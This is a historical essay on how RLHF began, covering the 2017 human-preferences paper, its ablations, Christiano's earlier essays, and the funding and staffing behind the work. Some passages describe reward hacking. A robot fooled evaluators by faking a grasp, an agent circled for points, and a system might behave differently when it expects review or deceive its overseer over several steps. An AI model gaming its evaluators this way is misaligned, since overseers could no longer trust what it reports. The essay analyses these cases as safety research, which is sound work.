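| Q*bert | Synthetic feedback again came near it slowly. With human feedback, the agent never beat the first level. |
| Space Invaders | Synthetic feedback never matched it, though the agent often passed the first level. |
| Breakout | Synthetic feedback never matched it. The agent scored 20, or 50 with enough comparisons. |
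| Enduro | Human feedback did better than the true score. |

On most of the games, human feedback did about as well as the same amount of synthetic feedback or slightly worse, and 5,500 human choices often worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues attributed the gap to mistakes, disagreements between contractors, and contractors working in bursts, which meant that too many choices came from one stage of training.

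Leike and colleagues were blunter in DeepMind's announcement, writing that the system "failed to work at all" on a couple of games such as Q*bert and Breakout. They may have meant the runs with human feedback, since the agent trained on synthetic feedback clearly improved at Breakout.

The agent failed on Q*bert when it learned from human feedback. Synthetic feedback eventually brought it close to the level it reached with the true score, so the learning algorithm could handle the game. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the human judges were the problem, because short clips of Q*bert can be confusing. If so, the overseers' difficulty in following the action limited what the system learned, even in a 1980s arcade game.

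Enduro is a driving game in which the player scores by overtaking. An agent that acts at random rarely passes another car, so it learns very little from the true score. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing, and their agent did better as a result. The algorithm trained on the true score was known to struggle with this game, and an older one, DQN, achieved scores comparable to those from human feedback. Although Leike and colleagues called the result superhuman, human feedback made up for a weakness in one algorithm and did not surpass what reinforcement learning could already do.

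The paper's settings also allow a rough check on how little the judges saw. They watched 5,500 pairs of clips, each clip 25 timesteps long, during a run of 50 million timesteps:

5,500 × 2 × 25 = 275,000 timesteps, or 0.55% of the run

At normal playing speed, that is about five hours of video out of more than 900. One version of the paper's abstract gives the share as "less than 1%", and the conference version gives it as about 0.1%. The smaller figure is too low for a full Atari run with these settings, but the argument that human feedback is practical holds with either figure.

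### The backflip and other tasks without a score

Matching a score that already exists is useful only as a test. To show what the method was for, the team taught three behaviours that the simulators did not reward, with the same settings as before:

- The one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and do another, from the 900 comparisons described earlier.
- A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg, from 800 comparisons in under an hour.
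- An Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars instead of passing them, from about 1,300 comparisons. It managed this for much of the time but got confused when the background changed.

The researchers gave this feedback themselves, so these cases do not show that a novice could have taught the same things. The results also have no score, so readers have to judge them from videos. In a later independent reproduction of OpenAI and DeepMind's work, an Enduro agent learned from human preferences to stay alongside other cars, which is some evidence that the result did not depend on the original team.

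OpenAI reported that a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. This fooled the evaluators into rewarding it. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth. This is a small case of the problem Christiano had raised in 2014, that an agent seeking approval will find actions the overseer approves of by mistake. The fix was easy because the researchers could see what had gone wrong and knew what information the evaluators lacked.

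A simpler limit of comparisons is also that people can only rank what the policy already does. If it never produces anything like the right behaviour, people can't guide it there by choosing between clips. The follow-up paper *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) therefore gave the agent recordings of human play from the start, in addition to comparisons.

### What happened when the team removed a part

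Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by removing or replacing them one at a time and retraining, a procedure known as ablation. They used synthetic feedback throughout, with 700 comparisons for each robot task and about 5,500 for each Atari game.

Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training was the most important change. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, and it repeated the same rally indefinitely. The Atari agents in this test had 5,000 early comparisons instead of 5,500 spread over the run, so a shortage of data does not explain the failure.

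Christiano and colleagues' explanation was that the policy's situation changes as it improves, so a reward model trained on early play captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player misses the ball constantly and rarely wins a point, so the reward model can probably learn much more about losing than about winning from early clips. Leike and colleagues instead emphasised that once feedback stops, the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations that nobody has judged. It may overestimate some of them, and the policy then learns to seek those situations out. Both accounts imply that people should keep giving feedback throughout training. A person comparing an endless rally with a winning shot would choose the winning shot, and the reward model would learn from that choice.

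The rest of the design had more mixed results. On some tasks, choosing questions by disagreement led to worse performance than choosing them at random, and Christiano and colleagues called their selection rule a crude approximation. They wrote that the software would ideally estimate how much each answer was worth, but they left that to later work.

Clips were much better than single frames on the robot tasks, where single frames would have required many more comparisons for the same result. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time to understand what was happening in even the shortest clip, so the team looked for the shortest length at which this no longer took up most of the viewing time.

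On the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varies a lot, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from exact numerical scores. In Atari, neither was consistently better. Christiano and colleagues said they used comparisons mainly because people gave them more consistently than scores. The ablation could not test this because a program supplied all the feedback. The claim therefore rests on the team's experience with its human judges.

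None of these tests measures how accurate the learned reward is. Another NIPS reviewer, who recommended accepting the paper, asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one. A policy can do well with a flawed reward model if it never reaches the situations where the model is wrong. The Pong agent shows how misleading that can be, because its reward model must have looked reasonable on the early play it learned from.

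### How much of the essays the paper put into practice

Most parts of the paper's algorithm resemble proposals in *Efficient feedback*, but the algorithm is much less like the safe agent Christiano had described earlier.

| Idea in the essays | In the 2017 paper |
|---|---|
| A model learns to predict human judgements while the main system trains | Yes |
| People compare outputs instead of scoring them | Yes |
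| People answer the most informative questions | Yes, but with mixed results |
| People judge a small random sample of the system's decisions | A small sample, but not a random one |
| The overseer can think for hours about each judgement | No, a few seconds |
| The system takes the single action with the highest expected approval | No, it maximises predicted reward over time |
| The overseer has the help of AI systems (amplification) | No |

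The requirement to keep collecting judgements also has a precedent in the essays. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, hosted on the website Arbital, notes that training data becomes less relevant as conditions change, and that developers can respond by labelling new examples while a system is in use. He wanted these examples to be chosen at random, and only after the system had acted. The system then could not tell which decisions a person would review, so good behaviour on the reviewed cases would be evidence of good behaviour on the rest. The 2017 algorithm does not provide that guarantee, because it picks pairs by disagreement and requests judgements less often as training proceeds. This hardly matters for a game-playing agent, but it would matter a great deal for a system that could behave differently when it expected a review.

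The overseer changed much more. In *Approval directed agents*, the system predicts what Hugh would conclude after a few hours of thought, possibly with assistants and the benefit of hindsight, whereas the contractors had three to five seconds and no help. Christiano had proposed in *Human in counterfactual loop* that reviewing very few decisions would leave people time to consider each one carefully, but the 2017 team used the time saved to collect thousands of quick choices. Quick choices were sensible for tasks that people can judge at a glance, but they meant the experiments could not show whether a reward model can learn to predict careful judgement.

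The agent's rule for choosing actions also changed. Arthur, the agent in the 2014 essay, takes whichever action Hugh would rate highest, so later consequences matter only if Hugh's rating reflects them. The 2017 algorithm instead trains its policy to maximize reward over time. In Atari, it discounts future reward by 1% per timestep, so a reward 100 steps away, or about seven seconds, still counts for 37% of an immediate one. The policy can therefore learn to do something that people dislike if it leads to enough that they like. By the standards of the 2014 essay, this is a goal-directed agent whose goal comes from human choices.

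The distinction affects safety when deceiving the overseer takes several steps. Arthur would take each step only if it expected Hugh to approve of it, whereas a policy that maximises reward over time can accept low reward on early steps to get more later. An agent of Arthur's kind could still make the gripper's mistake, since a misleading pose looks good to the overseer.

The two designs may have been somewhat closer in practice than their formulas suggest. The reviewer who asked about the accuracy of the learned reward suspected that people consider how promising the agent's position is as well as the reward earned within a clip. The Enduro contractors, who rewarded progress towards passing a car, seem to have done this. When people judge clips this way, the reward model learns something like Hugh's approval, which includes the person's own foresight. But the contractors' instructions discouraged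 this by telling them to decide only on what they could see, and the policy was still trained on the sum of the predictions over time.

The paper does not use amplification, and its experiments had little need for it because Christiano and colleagues chose tasks that an unaided person could judge. Christiano's larger plan depended on training systems with a practical amount of human feedback and on overseers keeping up with systems more capable than themselves. The paper tested the first requirement fairly completely but did not test the second.

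The overlap with the essays is also weaker evidence of their influence than it looks, because a team that had read only the academic literature could have assembled the same algorithm. Active learning was already a standard research topic, and earlier academic work had combined learned rewards with human preferences on simpler tasks. Two of the three NIPS reviewers thought the paper added little to such work apart from scale, and one of them called it a trivial extension. Christiano and colleagues trace their method to that research and cite none of his essays. The omission proves little, because machine learning papers seldom cite blog posts and Christiano, the first author, already knew what he had written.

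## What philanthropic grants paid for

The 2017 paper does not cite Christiano's essays, but in them he had acknowledged a funder. His own grant dates from 2015, too late to have paid for the original idea. Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI about three months before the paper came out, probably too late to have paid for the start of the experiments. Both grants could still have helped indirectly.

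### The grant for "Counterfactual Human Oversight"

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, selected Christiano's project at Berkeley for a $50,000 award. In the project summary, which appears on the institute's web page *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), Christiano compares two ways of running an AI system. A system that pursues a goal by itself needs little human involvement but could be dangerous if the goal is wrong. Leaving each decision to a human operator is safer but becomes more limiting and expensive as AI improves. He proposed to study a system between the two, whose behaviour would depend on what the operator would have done if involved.

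Christiano's grant summary asked how to keep the system from causing harm when it mispredicts the operator, and how to let the operator oversee work too complex for an unaided person to reason about. The first problem arises in the scheme from *Human in counterfactual loop*, and he later tried to solve the second with amplification. He did not mention comparisons or a learned reward in the summary, so the grant covered much of the thinking behind RLHF but not explicitly the method.

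In his 2016 essay on ALBA, Christiano acknowledged Future of Life Institute grant 2015-143898. This is almost certainly the grant on the award page, although the page doesn't give a number. The funder is the same, and the number begins with the year of the award. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, which announced the winners and summarised their projects, also lists only one project under Christiano's name.

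It is harder to say which essays the money supported. On his blog's front page, last updated on 2 February 2016, Christiano credited the institute with supporting the blog as a whole, which then had 41 essays. The grant cannot have paid for all of them, because he published "Approval directed agents" in December 2014, before the grant programme existed. ALBA clearly falls within the grant period, since most of the funded projects were due to start by September 2015. "Efficient feedback", the essay closest to the 2017 algorithm, existed by January 2016, but Christiano may have written it before the money arrived.

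*Supervising AI Growth* (Davey, 2016), published on the institute's website that October, described the funded work. In one example of active learning, a phone interrupts its owner's call with a calendar reminder. The software has no similar case to learn from, so it sends a record of the decision to a human evaluator, who asks the owner whether the interruption was welcome. For systems more capable than their human evaluators, Christiano again proposed having other AI systems help the evaluators.

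The 2017 team also used a form of active learning, and published their paper less than eight months after Davey's article. Christiano was therefore working on something very like RLHF while he held the grant. But the article is part of a series in which the institute promoted its own grants, and Davey does not separate what the money made possible from what Christiano was doing anyway.

Christiano's grant produced little that an academic funder would count. In *Making a Difference*, its annual report for 2016, the Future of Life Institute reported 43 peer-reviewed papers from the programme but attributed none of the publications it listed for that year to his grant. It described his work only as considering how to supervise increasingly powerful AI systems, a subject that OpenAI and DeepMind would soon take up. The institute credited a different grant, held by Benja Fallenstein of the Machine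 Intelligence Research Institute, with a paper on game theory whose first author was Jan Leike. The programme thus supported work by researchers on both sides of the later OpenAI–DeepMind collaboration, though Leike's paper was not about human feedback.

### How far $50,000 could go

Christiano's award was small even for this programme. In a review written about a year and a half after the projects began, Open Philanthropy said it was surprised by how little many of them cost. Their budgets averaged around $60,000 a year, which it thought was less than the cost of one graduate student. Christiano's entire award was smaller than that yearly average, and if it had to last the three years the programme allowed, it came to less than $17,000 a year.

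Christiano's $50,000 grant would have covered five months of full-time work at the rate he later offered independent researchers, which was $10,000 a month in 2017. The award page doesn't give the grant's length or a budget, so it is unclear from the page whether the money paid for his living costs, an assistant or something else.

The amount is also a poor guide to the judges' opinion of the proposal. The organisers had advised finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy, explaining its contribution to the programme, wrote that this advice had pushed budgets down and might have led some strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw. It suspected this was partly why some of the newest topics, including deep learning, were under-represented among the winners.

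That gap matters for the history of RLHF because the 2017 team claimed modern deep learning as its addition to earlier research. The experiments did not need a large grant. At about $61 per Atari game for computing and human labour, $50,000 would have covered roughly 800 runs. But it would not have paid six experienced researchers, or given a doctoral student in theoretical computer science the researchers' knowledge of how to make deep reinforcement learning work.

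### The programme behind the grant

The money came mostly from Elon Musk. After the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015, Musk announced a $10 million donation for research on keeping AI beneficial. Nearly 300 applicants competed in the first round of grants. On 1 July, the institute announced that it had chosen 37 teams and planned to give them about $7 million (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

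Musk's contribution to that round was capped at $6 million. Open Philanthropy, which had been following the applications, decided that there were more good proposals than this would cover and added $1,186,000. Good Ventures, one of the two organisations that created Open Philanthropy, dates the award to August 2015 in *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*. The institute's later totals differ slightly, with $7.1 million in its annual report and $6.5 million in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

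The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a research centre at Oxford led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The other 36 averaged about $150,000, three times what Christiano received. Stuart Russell, a professor at Christiano's own university, was awarded $342,727 (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*). Like Christiano's project, Russell's concerned how AI systems could learn what people want, but with systems inferring this from people's behaviour instead of asking for their judgement. Open Philanthropy grouped the two projects, along with one led by Owain Evans, as different approaches to learning human values. It thought early attempts of this kind might be useful to later researchers, but said it had low confidence about which directions were promising. Russell's grant was nearly seven times the size of Christiano's, yet Christiano's line of work led to InstructGPT. One such comparison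 proves little, but it doesn't support the idea that grant size decided which approach succeeded.

Dario Amodei, who later managed Christiano at OpenAI, was then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and sat on the programme's review panel. In the first round he argued for advancing 11 proposals. Ten advanced, and four of those eventually received money. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that the ten would not have reached the second round without him. It does not name the proposals, so it is unclear whether Christiano's was among them.

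The programme may have influenced RLHF more through a reviewer, Amodei, than through a grantee. Amodei helped review the first-round applications, so he probably read Christiano's proposal about two years before the joint paper. Open Philanthropy also raised the possibility that taking part had strengthened Amodei's engagement with AI safety, but it was not confident of this. However, Amodei and Christiano moved in the same small circle and could as easily have met in other ways.

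### Which projects would have gone ahead anyway

In a review, Open Philanthropy tried to judge what the programme had changed. It sorted many of the 37 grants into groups but left most of them unnamed to avoid damaging anyone's reputation.

| Open Philanthropy's description | Number of grants |
|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 |
| Promising, and unlikely to have happened without the programme | 9 |
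| Policy and strategy projects, at least some of which would probably have happened anyway | 6 |
| Held by people or organisations in the effective altruism community who were somewhat likely to do similar work anyway | 8 |
| Held by the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme | 2 |

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. If the review's groups do not overlap, they account for 29 grants and leave eight unclassified. Open Philanthropy also estimated that the panel had ranked about eight projects too low to be funded before it contributed, but these are not necessarily the eight unclassified grants. The review does not place Christiano's grant in any of the groups, and his social connections are not a sound basis for guessing whether it belongs in one.

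Christiano wrote "Approval directed agents" before the institute's grant programme existed, and he was a doctoral student throughout the period. This suggests that he would have continued writing about AI safety without the institute's money, though perhaps less or later. A grant of this size could have replaced a few months of teaching or summer work, which is enough time to write the essays that matter most to the history of RLHF.

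Open Philanthropy noted that the programme would have gone ahead without its contribution. It thought the extra money probably had a relatively small effect on the wider benefits, such as making AI safety a more respectable subject. It had also become more worried about researchers who present work they were already doing as safety research to win a grant. Christiano's proposal does not fit that description, because his existing academic work was on something else.

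### Christiano's other support before 2017

That academic work was a doctorate in Berkeley's theory of computing group, supervised by a committee under the theorist Umesh Vazirani. *Manipulation-resistant online learning* (Christiano, 2017) presented the results in the spring of the year the joint paper appeared. Although Berkeley had not admitted Christiano to write the essays, the doctoral programme helped make them possible by giving him a university affiliation and considerable freedom over his time.

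In September 2019, Christiano was also a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, according to *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019). Bergal does not say when he started or whether he was paid. An associate may receive only an affiliation, so the post is weak evidence of financial support for the essays.

Christiano's relationship with Open Philanthropy began earlier. *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015) summarises advice he gave the organisation while it was investigating the risks of AI. He was very unsure whether faster AI progress would make the world safer or more dangerous overall. But he thought a funder concerned about safety would probably reduce the risks by entering the field and pushing it in a safer direction, even if it funded work that might speed up the technology. He also favoured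 bringing more talented researchers into the field.

Open Philanthropy did something very similar two years later, when it gave OpenAI $30 million. By then Christiano was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors. His 2015 remarks show that he approved of such a strategy before OpenAI existed, but not that he proposed the grant, since he was one of many people Open Philanthropy consulted. Neither the conversation notes nor the later account of the grant includes what he earned as an advisor, so that part of his income before 2017 is unclear.

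### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it had recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. The money was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on any of its work. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had replied by proposing this larger arrangement. This suggests that OpenAI wanted to do safety research before the grant gave it a reason to.

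Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its relationship with OpenAI. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work there with another board member. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research where there was promising work to do, careful analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

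Open Philanthropy justified the grant largely by the importance of AI laboratories. It wanted to be close to organisations outside universities and government that were trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed leading researchers. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two best examples. It argued that such organisations could give researchers a good environment for technical safety work, make that work seem more legitimate to others, and influence policy if transformative AI seemed near. Safety researchers would also have better career prospects if leading laboratories hired people to do safety work.

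The history of RLHF partly supports this argument. Christiano had published essays for more than two years while most researchers, as he recalls, thought the approach impractical. Once he had colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind, they published experiments that other researchers could examine and repeat. This suggests that laboratories mattered, but it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy's money did. Open Philanthropy's argument also implies that grants to people outside the laboratories, like Christiano's in 2015, could have only a limited effect.

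The dates make it unlikely that the grant caused the 2017 paper. Open Philanthropy already described Christiano as an OpenAI researcher when it announced the grant, and the paper appeared three months later, in June. That left very little time to receive the money, choose a project, arrange a collaboration with another company, run the experiments and write up the results. Negotiations had begun before the announcement, so OpenAI could have made plans expecting the money. But the experiments were cheap, and Open Philanthropy noted that OpenAI had other significant sources of money, so OpenAI had little reason to wait for the grant.

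The grant more plausibly influenced what followed. It ran for three years from March 2017, during which OpenAI's first attempt with a small language model disappointed Christiano and Radford, and Irving's team completed its first language project. A board member who visited every week and asked about alignment could have made it easier to keep researchers on slow work. But the money was unrestricted, so no particular salary or experiment can be traced to it. Open Philanthropy wrote that working closely with OpenAI was more likely to have the impact it wanted than supporting any single line of research.

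Two other details suggest that Karnofsky had less to change as a board member, so one should expect a smaller effect from his seat. Open Philanthropy said that OpenAI's leaders already appeared to share its values, including its concern about the risks of advanced AI. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, but was no longer aware of any clear disagreement. Open Philanthropy planned to ask each year whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. That is also the right question for the history of RLHF, but it cannot be answered from public dates and research papers, which do not record what OpenAI's managers would have done without Karnofsky.

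### Ties between the funder and the laboratory

Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were also its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. OpenAI staff reviewed the announcement before it appeared.

These ties raise a concern about conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy's view that OpenAI and DeepMind were the leading candidates rested "in large part on the views of our technical advisors", two of whom worked for OpenAI, which received the money. Open Philanthropy did not say which advisers had given that opinion, and many people with no stake in OpenAI would have named the same two laboratories in 2017. It also disclosed the ties, so readers could allow for them.

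The ties between Open Philanthropy and OpenAI also make it hard to separate the influence of grants on RLHF from that of laboratories. After March 2017, Open Philanthropy's director, Karnofsky, helped oversee safety at OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy took advice from OpenAI's staff. Karnofsky may have been partly responsible for any patience OpenAI showed Christiano's team, and any case he made for alignment research may have repeated what Christiano and Amodei had told him at home. Treating the laboratory's patience as evidence for the role of laboratories, and Karnofsky's board seat as evidence for the role of grants, may therefore count the same influence twice.

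### Christiano as a funder

By this time, Christiano was making grants himself. In *Funding for alignment research*, Christiano (2017) announced in August that he planned to give about $120,000 that year to people studying alignment independently. He offered $10,000 a month for one to 12 months, and had already allocated $70,000 in two rounds. In the first round, Peter Scheyer received $20,000, and Chris Pasek and Ryan Carey were awarded $10,000 each. He dated that round to October 2017, two months after the date on the document, but he also mentioned a round "last October", so he probably meant 2016. He did not say where the money came from, only that an unnamed non-profit would pay the recipients and that his employers were not involved. He later stopped making the grants.

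Christiano's list of topics included amplification, helping an overseer evaluate an AI system's actions, and finding out how few reward labels a system can learn from. He expected to support subjects outside the usual machine learning research programmes, or people with unusual backgrounds. OpenAI was by then paying for his experiments, and he used philanthropic money for questions that laboratories and universities were likely to neglect. Small grants can fill this role, which is narrower than starting RLHF.

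Christiano also proposed a way for funders and researchers to divide the credit. After the work was done, he would estimate its value, and the researcher could sell him up to half of the credit for more funding. In his example, Alice receives $60,000 for six months' research, which he later values at $300,000. She then sells him 30% of the credit for $90,000. He thought the funder's and researcher's shares should generally add up to 100%, so that nobody counted the same achievement twice.

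Shares of credit are different from counterfactual effects, which need not add up to 100%. Suppose that a project worth 100 needs both a grant and a laboratory, and that nothing could replace either of them:

effect of the grant = 100 − 0 = 100

effect of the laboratory = 100 − 0 = 100

If a project worth 100 needed both the grant and the laboratory to happen at all, each had an effect of 100, although together they produced only 100. If other donors would have replaced most of the grant, and the project would then have been worth 95, the laboratory's effect is still 100 but the grant's is only 5. OpenAI's position in the 2017 experiments was much closer to the second case, because it had other donors, had already hired Christiano and needed little money for each run.

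## What OpenAI supplied in 2016 and 2017

OpenAI could probably have paid for the 2017 experiments without Open Philanthropy's grant. It is harder to tell whether Christiano could have run them without OpenAI, because it gave him a salary, a manager, engineers, software, computers, paid labellers and an audience all at once. A university could have provided some of these just as easily.

### A job on a team of two

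Christiano first went to OpenAI as an intern. In a mid-2016 newsletter, the Future of Life Institute reported the internship, listed four of his recent essays and described him as a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had written "Efficient feedback" by then, so the internship cannot have given him the idea of training a model to predict people's judgements.

Dario Amodei arrived at OpenAI at about the same time. In an interview about three weeks after the joint paper came out, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), he said he had joined around July 2016. He said OpenAI then had about 55 staff and that its safety team consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person due to start within weeks.

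Christiano started full-time in 2017 and recalls that the project seemed worthwhile at the time. If work began only then, the team had less than six months before the paper appeared in June, and Christiano was also finishing his doctorate that spring. In *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described his job as writing code, running experiments and working out what researchers would need to know to build aligned AI five to 20 years later.

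A university could have afforded to employ Christiano. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley was working on a closely related problem with a much larger grant than Christiano's, and Amodei told Wiblin that several university groups did very good work in machine learning. But a junior academic would have had less freedom to choose this project than Christiano had at OpenAI, where he mainly had to convince Amodei. Two of the paper's three conference reviewers thought it added little except scale, and a researcher whose next job depends on such reviews has a reason to work on something else.

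In early 2017, OpenAI's commitment to safety research was still limited. It was letting two interested people out of a staff of 55 pursue the subject, but had not yet built a large programme around them. Amodei said that most of his colleagues considered safety worth thinking about, but that many doubted anyone could do useful work on it yet.

### Human oversight as a machine-learning problem

Amodei and Christiano had already written a paper together, while Amodei was at Google and Christiano was at Berkeley. In June 2016 Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five research problems, using the example of a robot that cleans an office. They sorted accidents by what had gone wrong in the design:

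- The designer gave the system the wrong objective.
- The designer knows the right objective, or has some way of checking it, such as asking a person, but checking is too expensive to do often.
- The objective is right, but the system learns badly, for example because its training data differs from the conditions it meets later.

Amodei and colleagues used the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of training a system when checking its objective takes too much human effort to do often. In their example, a cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep phones. It can only occasionally ask people in the office whether they have lost anything, so it has to learn from a few answers how to treat everything else it finds.

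Put this way, the problem is familiar in machine learning and has the same structure as Christiano's semi-supervised reinforcement learning. Researchers can work on it without believing in superintelligent machines, and Amodei and colleagues argued that discussing extreme scenarios could lead to needless speculation.

The framing also left out much of what worried Christiano, who expected overseers to face actions they could not understand. It assumed that the person's answer was correct and only difficult to obtain. The 2017 experiments kept this simplification.

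Safety researchers had good reason to present the subject this way. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, Conn (2016) recalled that researchers at that summer's White House meetings on AI often insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues. Amodei told Wiblin that many machine learning researchers associated AI safety with machines rising up against their creators, and worried about encouraging such fears. He wanted problems with both present-day and long-term versions, so that people could test solutions immediately.

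In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among Anthropic's founders, a speaker who is evidently Chris Olah recalls talking to about 20 researchers at Google Brain, then Google's main AI research group, to build support for publishing the paper. He thinks its list of problems has not held up especially well, but that the paper mattered as a "consensus-building exercise" among credible people at different institutions.

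OpenAI deserves little credit for "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Only one of the paper's six authors, John Schulman, worked there. Three were at Google Brain, one was at Stanford, and Christiano was at Berkeley. OpenAI contributed by hiring the people who had made the case for this work, and by July 2017 Amodei, Christiano and Schulman all worked there.

### Amodei's case for human judges

According to Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he considered using the first experiments only to show that a system could learn from a practical amount of feedback generated by a program. Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that going straight to human feedback would be more compelling.

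This advice fits what Amodei was saying at the time. He had come to AI from physics, and while working on speech recognition he noticed that a system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech did terribly with British or Indian accents. He told Wiblin that long chains of reasoning easily lose touch with reality, and that he was suspicious of research without experiments to correct it. Christiano had spent more than two years writing essays made up largely of such reasoning.

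Using human contractors mattered because the critics' objection was about people. A program answers instantly, costs nothing and never contradicts itself. An experiment with a program could have shown that 5,500 answers were enough to learn a game, but a sceptic could have replied that people would get tired, disagree or misread the clips. The contractors did so to some extent, and most of the policies still learned.

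A program also needs a score to judge which clip is better. For the backflip, the researchers could have used their own hand-written formula, but it had produced a less elegant flip than human feedback did. Comparing clips with that formula would have trained the robot to satisfy the formula, and the project would have lost its clearest demonstration that people can teach a behaviour they find hard to define.

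Human feedback also helped distinguish the paper from earlier research. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they chose questions for the judges in much the same way as Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had in 2012, but point out that nobody had tested the 2012 method with real human feedback. Without human judges, they could not have claimed this difference, and the reviewers who saw little in the paper beyond scale would have had a stronger case.

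Researchers still often use synthetic feedback. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues attribute this to the cost and complexity of studies with real people in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*.

A university supervisor could have given Amodei's advice, since academics had already trained systems on human feedback. W. Bradley Knox's TAMER system, for example, learned a reward from people's ratings. The story rests on Christiano's memory, although he had no obvious reason to invent one that credits someone else. The team also did not abandon the original plan, since it used synthetic feedback for most of its runs, including every test in which it removed part of the algorithm.

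### Tom Brown and the engineering

Tom Brown was the third OpenAI author. He is a self-taught engineer and former start-up founder who once got a B-minus in linear algebra, according to the Lightcone Podcast's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025). A speaker in Anthropic's conversation, almost certainly Brown, recalls wanting to help with AI safety in 2016 despite not being great at maths. Some advisers told him he would need to be extremely good at decision theory, and others doubted that AI would become powerful enough to matter. People at OpenAI told him he could contribute through engineering, which he says was basically why he joined.

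Tom Brown probably ran the labelling system, and may have built it. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" does not describe who built what, but its instructions to labellers told them to contact "@tom on slack" if the website ran out of clips for more than a couple of minutes. The conference version, which appeared after Brown had moved to Google Brain, notes that he did the work at OpenAI. Alex Ray, who is not an author of the paper, wrote OpenAI's announcement with Amodei and Christiano.

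The best evidence of how hard the engineering was is *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), in which Matthew Rahtz describes rebuilding the system alone as a side project. He expected it to take three months, and it took eight. Getting the code to work on even a supposedly simple task took four times as long as writing the first version. A fault in how the software rescaled rewards and images held him up for a couple of months, during which the reward model's accuracy looked good. When he later repeated a training run that had succeeded, it worked only one time in three.

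Rahtz's experience suggests that a capable outsider could build the system without a laboratory, so OpenAI's engineers were not indispensable. But Rahtz knew from the start that the method worked and could copy the published settings. The original team had neither advantage, yet it finished faster than Rahtz did, if Christiano remembers the timing correctly. A theorist completing a thesis could hardly have done that alone.

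Engineering help was among the OpenAI contributions that a university would have found hardest to match. Doctoral students usually write the code for their own papers, and a professor would have struggled to offer an engineer like Brown a permanent job building tools for someone else's idea. Amodei told Wiblin that industrial labs, in which he included OpenAI, had been winning the competition for talent. He admitted to some bias, but Brown's career is consistent with the claim.

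OpenAI may also have supplied knowledge that was hard to get from papers. Amodei said that researchers tell each other a lot that is hard to put in print. Schulman, who had led the development of the algorithm that trained the robots, also worked at OpenAI, but Christiano and colleagues do not mention any help from him. They thank three OpenAI colleagues, Andrej Karpathy, Igor Mordatch and Jack Clark, for reading drafts.

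### Software anyone could use

Almost all the existing software came from outside OpenAI or was free to outsiders:

| Component | What it did | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | Ran the neural networks | Google |
| Arcade Learning Environment | Provided the Atari games | Academic researchers, 2013 |
| MuJoCo | Simulated the robots' physics | Todorov and colleagues, 2012 |
| OpenAI Gym | Gave the software a standard way to connect to the tasks | OpenAI, 2016 |
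| TRPO | Trained the robot policies | Schulman and colleagues, mostly at Berkeley, 2015 |
| A2C | Trained the Atari policies | Adapted from a method published by DeepMind researchers in 2016 |

Universe, OpenAI's more ambitious software, was less useful. It connected AI agents to thousands of browser games, and Amodei had hoped to study safety with it. He told Wiblin that its design made machine learning difficult and that OpenAI was giving it less priority. Universe did provide a memorable example of a badly chosen reward. In a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets, the agent found a small lagoon full of them and circled there without finishing the race.

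In August 2017 OpenAI released a version of its new human-feedback code, called RL-Teacher. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* describes its three parts: a reward model that works with any agent, an example agent, and a website where people compare clips. Without the agents, the whole system was less than 1,000 lines of Python. Because so little of the code was new, a university group could have had nearly all the software before the project began, and could download most of the rest two months after the paper came out.

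### What the computing cost

Industrial laboratories had more computing power than universities, as Amodei pointed out to Wiblin, and many people assume that this is why the work happened at one. The arXiv version of the paper contains evidence against this in a footnote. Christiano and colleagues ran each Atari experiment on a rented virtual machine with 16 processors and one Nvidia K80 graphics chip. It cost about $700 a month, and a run took about a day. They compared this with the cost of 5,000 human judgements at the US minimum wage, then $7.25 an hour:

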